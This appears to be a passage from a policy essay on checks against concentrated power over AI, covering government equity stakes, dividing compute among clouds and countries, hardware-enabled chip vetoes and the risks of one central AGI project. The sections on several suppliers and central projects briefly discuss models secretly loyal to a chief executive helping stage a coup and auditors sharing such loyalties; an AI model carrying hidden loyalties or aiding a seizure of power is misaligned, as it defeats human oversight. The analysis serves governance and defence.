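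This is a good argument for sharing in the growth of companies, but not for letting officials pick them. The government could use tax revenue to buy a small part of every large listed company at the market price. If such a fund were worth $62.5 billion and had 2% of its money in OpenAI, it would lose $125 million if OpenAI's value fell by a tenth, compared with $6.25 billion if it held only OpenAI shares. Officials would have much less reason to protect OpenAI, and the public's income would depend less on AI companies. But the public would also gain less if AI companies grew much faster than everything else.

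### What a determined president could undo

Many of these rules would work well under a president who respected them, but they would be less reliable under one who wanted to use the government's shares to reward friends or punish critics.

| Protection | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| A rule separating offices within a department | The department's head |
| An executive order | The president |
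| Voting limits in a share agreement, such as Intel's | The department and the company together |
| Ownership limits, waiting periods or sale dates in a statute | Congress |
| A statute protecting fund managers from dismissal | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
| Constitutional protection, as in Alaska | Voters |

Intel depends on the department that would ask to change its agreement with the government, so the agreement offers less protection than its terms suggest. A law would offer more, but a president can still act first and wait for someone to sue, as happened with the Intel stake.

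Denying one agency the power to buy equity stakes does not necessarily stop the government from buying them. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller 2026) cites a person familiar with the process, who says lawmakers had already shown the Office of Strategic Capital that it could not seek stakes, by declining to pass proposals that would have allowed it. But other agencies have bought stakes under other laws. To prevent this, Congress would have to bar all government agencies from buying stakes without its express authorisation.

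Such a ban would also need someone able to enforce it in court. Taxpayers generally cannot sue in federal court just because they object to how the government spends money, and the company involved may be afraid to sue. Congress could give competitors a clear right to sue. It could also remove the voting rights from any shares bought illegally, so that officials would gain less from a long court case.

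The independence of Sanders's commission would depend heavily on the courts. His bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. A president who replaced four commissioners would control half the votes in every large AI company. Under Kalash's plan, a president who took over the fund would gain much less, because the fund's shares would carry few or no votes.

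Even perfect separation of these roles would leave the government's other powers in place. Under the MONITOR Act, for example, the Commerce Department could delay OpenAI's next model without owning any shares in the company. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court would therefore matter at least as much as which department ran the process.

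## Dividing control of compute among several holders

If a newspaper rents all its compute from one cloud company, an official who wants to silence it needs to pressure only that company. Moving the government's shares into a separate fund would not help the newspaper. Several proposals would instead divide control of compute among companies, branches of government or countries, so that no single holder could command or cut off all of it.

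### Three providers out of five

Suppose an official wants to run an illegal surveillance programme that needs the compute of three of a country's five equal cloud providers. Each provider gives in with probability 0.3. If one such company owned all the compute, the official would succeed with probability 0.3. If the five decide independently, the probability that at least three give in is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

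The three terms cover exactly three, four and five providers giving in.

Dividing control nearly halves the official's chances, but only because the providers decide separately. If all five need the same licence, and a threat to revoke it works on all of them or none, the probability is 0.3 again. The probability is also 0.3 if three of the five rely on one supplier and give in together, because the official then needs only that group.

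Dividing control makes things worse when the companies are weak. If each gives in with probability 0.6, the official succeeds with probability 0.6 against one company and about 0.68 against five. Breaking up a strong company could also help the official, since smaller companies may be easier to threaten. It would do so if it raised each company's chance of giving in from 0.3 to more than about 0.39.

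A thief trying to steal a model needs to compromise only one of five holders. If each holder has an independent 0.3 chance of being compromised, the thief succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Adding holders therefore protects the public only against someone who needs several of them, and even then the holders' independence matters more than their number.

| Design | What it divides | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
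|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Clouds from model developers | Regulators and courts | The same few clouds remain |
| Equal access | Owning a cloud from choosing its customers | A regulator | Clouds discriminate in ways that are hard to see |
| Public compute | Supply, between the state and companies | The legislature, through the budget | Officials choose the users |
| Several suppliers | Government purchases | Purchasing rules and auditors | The suppliers share a cloud |
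| Shared frontier access | Use of the best models | Contracts or statute | The executive controls who gets in |
| Data centres in several democracies | Location and legal authority | Host governments | One company owns them all |
| Mutual vetoes | Permission to run chips | The chips themselves | One state breaks the protections |

### Splitting clouds from model developers

Structural separation would stop cloud companies from owning the AI models that run on their clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 62% of the world's cloud revenue, and all three make AI models. Ramzanali argues in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* that Congress should make them sell their cloud businesses.

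Vanderbilt University's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) proposes separating companies that provide rented computers and the basic tools for building on them from companies that provide AI models, applications and finished software. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. An agency would decide which group each of the hundreds of individual products belongs to, but companies would have to separate even if the agency did nothing.

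A cloud company without its own models would have no competitive reason to keep chips from a developer. Officials would also have fewer ways to threaten it. For example, they could not use a case against Google's search business to influence a cloud that Google no longer owned. But the same three clouds would remain, so an official who wanted to control compute would not have to persuade any more companies than before.

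The Vanderbilt plan also exempts companies that run computers only for their own use, as Meta does. A developer rich enough to build data centres could still own both the chips and the models. Google might be able to sell its cloud and build another for its own use.

The wealth-fund bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate would give large AI companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else they do. But it counts data centres and models as parts of the same business, so one company could keep both. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists another option, banning chip designers from investing in AI developers. Such a ban would have prohibited Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI.

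Separation has a mixed record in other industries. A 1906 law barred American railways from carrying coal from their own mines, but in 1909 the Supreme Court allowed them to own shares in coal companies. A similar loophole would matter in AI, because Amazon and Google hold large non-voting stakes in Anthropic. In banking, a 1933 law separated ordinary banks from securities firms. Regulators began loosening it in the 1980s, and Congress repealed the ban on common ownership in 1999.

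The best-measured result comes from telecoms. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from entering other industries and made it license its more than 7,800 patents free of charge. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) cites research that found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecoms. The researchers attributed the rise to the free licensing, so it is better evidence for sharing technology than for splitting companies, and they did not measure political power. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly until another settlement broke it up in 1984. By the end of 2006, mergers had put six of the seven resulting regional companies under two owners.

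### A duty to serve everyone

Equal-access rules let a company keep its cloud but limit its freedom to choose customers. They usually require the company to serve anyone who wants to use the cloud lawfully, and to give similar customers similar prices and service. A company would break these rules if it dropped a newspaper as a customer, or moved the newspaper's computing jobs to the back of the queue, because a minister complained.

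In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania think separation is easier to enforce than equal access. A regulator can easily tell whether a company owns a forbidden business, but has to keep monitoring the company to know whether it treats its customers fairly. They add that equal access requires equal pricing, because a cloud provider could otherwise exclude a customer by setting a price the customer can't afford. During a chip shortage, the regulator would also need to see the waiting list. If the regulator answers to the minister who complained, the newspaper would need its own right to sue.

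A duty to serve could also make it harder for companies to refuse a government. *AI Neutrality* (Vanderbilt University, 2026) and *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) both propose extending neutrality rules to model developers. The Vanderbilt plan would ban only unreasonable discrimination between similar users, so Anthropic could probably still forbid mass surveillance if the rule applied to every customer. But a duty to serve every lawful use would have forced Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms.

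Congress required railways to provide fair and equal treatment in 1887. Ten years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator could not set their rates, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906. Federal regulators have repeatedly adopted and repealed neutrality rules for broadband, and a court struck down the latest version in 2025. A narrower telecoms rule from 1996 made it easier to switch companies by letting customers keep their phone numbers. Ramzanali wants cloud providers to transfer customers' data free of charge, also to make switching easier. If such a rule cut the cost of replacing Merrowby's transcription service from $60 million to $30 million, the health ministry would save money by moving to the cheaper rival.

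The European Union may soon apply some of these duties to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. In June 2026 the European Commission provisionally concluded that both should count as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, partly because customers find it hard to leave, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that a final decision could come within weeks. The companies would then have six months to make their services work with rivals' and to stop favouring their own products. The Commission is a useful independent enforcer because American officials do not control it, but they can still put pressure on it. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports that the act has already complicated trade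 talks with President Trump.

### Public compute

A public option, such as a public library or the parcel post, is a service that the state offers at a set price alongside private ones. Sitaraman and Narechania propose one for cloud computing. A campaign group that lost access to its private cloud could move to the public one, and university researchers could test a company's claims without renting compute from its investors.

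*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that compute is easy to measure and to withhold, which makes shared compute both necessary and hard to build. Compute is just as easy to withhold when the state owns it. A minister who could not influence Amazon might tell a public data centre to stop serving a campaign group. Fixed funding, published rules for allocating computing time, and dividing the machines among universities and regional governments would help prevent this. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also look to federalism and separated powers as models for governing AI.

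A public system would struggle to keep up with private companies. To match 1% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, it would need the equivalent of 120,000 to 160,000 H100s. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.6 billion to $4.8 billion. Because world capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, the system's share would fall to 0.3% within a year unless the legislature paid for more chips. Each new request for money would give politicians another chance to attach conditions. The system would also have to buy its chips from the same few companies as everyone else.

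### Several suppliers for one government

In a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armed forces buy AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If one developer's models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, another developer's models might notice or refuse to take part in a coup.

Using several suppliers gives little protection if they all depend on the same infrastructure. In October 2025 a mistake at Amazon's cloud took down both WhatsApp and Signal, so anyone who relied on one as a backup for the other lost both. There are also few developers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' paid use of language models through APIs in 2025, and warns that their failures could hit many companies at once. A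 purchasing rule should therefore require separate clouds as well as separate developers.

Dividing control of compute among several holders protects a government from its suppliers better than it protects citizens from their government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for example, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Abuse would be harder if the most dangerous systems could run only with approval from models made by two independent developers. If each model independently had a 0.3 probability of approving an abusive order, the probability that both would approve it would be 0.09.

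Forethought also suggests contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous uses. It considers this relatively easy to put into practice, but wrote that before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits. Companies may now need a statute to protect them before they ask for a veto.

### Sharing the best models with legislatures and auditors

The executive order of June 2026 arranged early access to new models for the executive branch, but Congress and the courts have no similar arrangement. Forethought would share access more widely, but differently for each capability:

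- **Military:** few people would have access, but several government bodies would oversee development and use.
- **Cyberattack and defence:** people who protect critical systems would get access first.
- **AI research:** employees and auditors would have access, so that nobody could create secret loyalties that others were unable to detect.
- **Political and military strategy:** most of this would be public. The rest would go to groups such as auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

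An opposition legislator could then use a model as good as the president's to examine a surveillance programme, but she would also need staff who understood the results. Forethought's 2026 policy ideas include technical fellowships, specially built tools, and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised Congress on science. They also include giving the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, more capacity to examine AI in national security.

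Current bills would mainly strengthen the executive. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes one under which developers could face fines of at least $100,000 a day for denying the National Security Agency access to their models. That minimum equals about 47 seconds of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that, under a draft bill from June, outside organisations would audit frontier developers, but a single centre in the Commerce Department would license all the auditors. An official who controlled that centre could put pressure on every auditor at once, as one licence can bind all five cloud providers.

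### Data centres in several democracies

Forethought also proposes spreading AI development and the compute supply chain across several countries. An American official could not directly order a French company to switch off a data centre in France. But if Amazon owned the data centre, the official could pressure Amazon at home, and even a French company might need American export licences for its chips. The host government could also misuse its power over the site.

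Countries could also formally agree to share decisions. Forethought's example is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic weapons against third parties without the other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in January 1948, when the United States needed its help less.

### Chips that need another country's consent

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore a veto that would be harder to withdraw. Each AI chip would contain a security processor in a tamper-resistant case. The chip would run only while it had a current licence with a valid digital signature, a code that only the signer can produce but anyone can check.

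If American chips needed a Chinese signature to keep running and Chinese chips needed an American one, either country could halt much of the other's AI by refusing to renew its signature. Aarne and Petrie do not expect countries to use this power regularly. A country that was falling behind could threaten to use it when negotiating for a slowdown or a share of the technology. In another version, the chips would enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and accept new rules only if all or most participating states had signed them.

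The more states' signatures a chip needs, the easier it is to shut down, rightly or wrongly. Suppose there are five states, and each would independently and wrongly refuse to sign with probability 0.3. If a chip needs all five signatures, any one state can stop it, and the probability of a wrongful shutdown is about 0.83. If any one signature is enough, all five would have to refuse, and the probability is about 0.002. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature to limit abuse, but then other states couldn't veto a government's dangerous project, because that government could keep signing its own licences. They also suggest always letting small clusters of chips run whatever their owners want.

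Two rival blocs could each design a security processor for the same chip, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they inspected one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The worst failure would be for one state to find a secret way around the protections and then refuse to sign the update that fixed them. That state would be free of the rules while everyone else still had to obey them. Fear of this could stop states from joining.

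Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that such agreements could still last. They assume that winning the AI race is worth up to 1.5 times as much to a state as the existing balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe could then deter both sides. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping it. This is close to break-even, and a state that thought the risk was only 5% would have reason to cheat. Aarne and Petrie call these guarantees speculative.

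### What division costs

Dividing compute can lose the advantages of scale. Five developers with a fifth of the chips each cannot train as large a model as one developer with all of them, and they pay for much of the same work five times. American railway companies once competed so hard to build track that many went bankrupt and abandoned lines. Corrigan notes that AT&T's monopoly profits helped pay for Bell Labs, which did much of the early work on semiconductors and lasers. But AT&T also withheld inventions that might have hurt its business, including the answering machine, so the public did not always benefit from that scale.

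Having more holders also means having more places to secure. If a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing a model from any one developer, the chance of at least one theft in a year from five equally capable developers is about 9.6%. For a model that could help design a biological weapon, a single theft might be enough to cause a disaster.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with a few trusted organisations that watch one another. This seems right for models that could help with weapons, since having a few holders removes the advantage a sole holder would have, while expanding access to thousands mostly adds opportunities for theft. Forethought sees little danger in making most other capabilities public.

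### One central project

Some people prefer a single, state-directed AI project. It would offer thieves fewer targets, and it could spend more time on safety because no domestic rival would be close to overtaking it. Its effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, point out that a bigger American lead might reduce the pressure to race, but might also lead China to speed up.

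The main argument against a central project is that anyone who wanted to seize control of AI would need to capture only one organisation. Outsiders would know too little to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project's own AI auditors might share those loyalties. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to let others use its best models. The government and armed forces would also depend on a single supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect all their systems.

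In work published by Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western AI development is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leans towards a project shared between countries, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that because a single project could come to dominate the world, the case is stronger for a project run by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares and a time limit. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralising, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

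The security argument is weaker if a government can protect several projects well. Five projects that each had a 0.4% annual risk of theft would together be about as safe as one with a 2% risk. The argument about racing is harder to answer. A law could set the same safety standards for every developer, but legislators would have to keep it up to date with the technology and resist the companies' lobbying.

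If a government does centralise AI development, Forethought would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the resulting models. Legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries would oversee the project. Its rules would forbid using AI for the gain of one person or party, and no official could make major decisions alone. Forethought's later policy ideas add a governing board drawn from several groups, compulsory outside audits and a sunset clause, which would end the project on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. They also include preparing this plan in advance, because a government in a crisis tends to use whatever plan already exists.

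The sunset clause may be the least reliable of these safeguards. By the closing date, the project might control most of the country's compute, and its leaders might be powerful enough to get any extension they wanted. Leaving the chips with several independent owners from the start would be safer, because the project would then need their continued consent.
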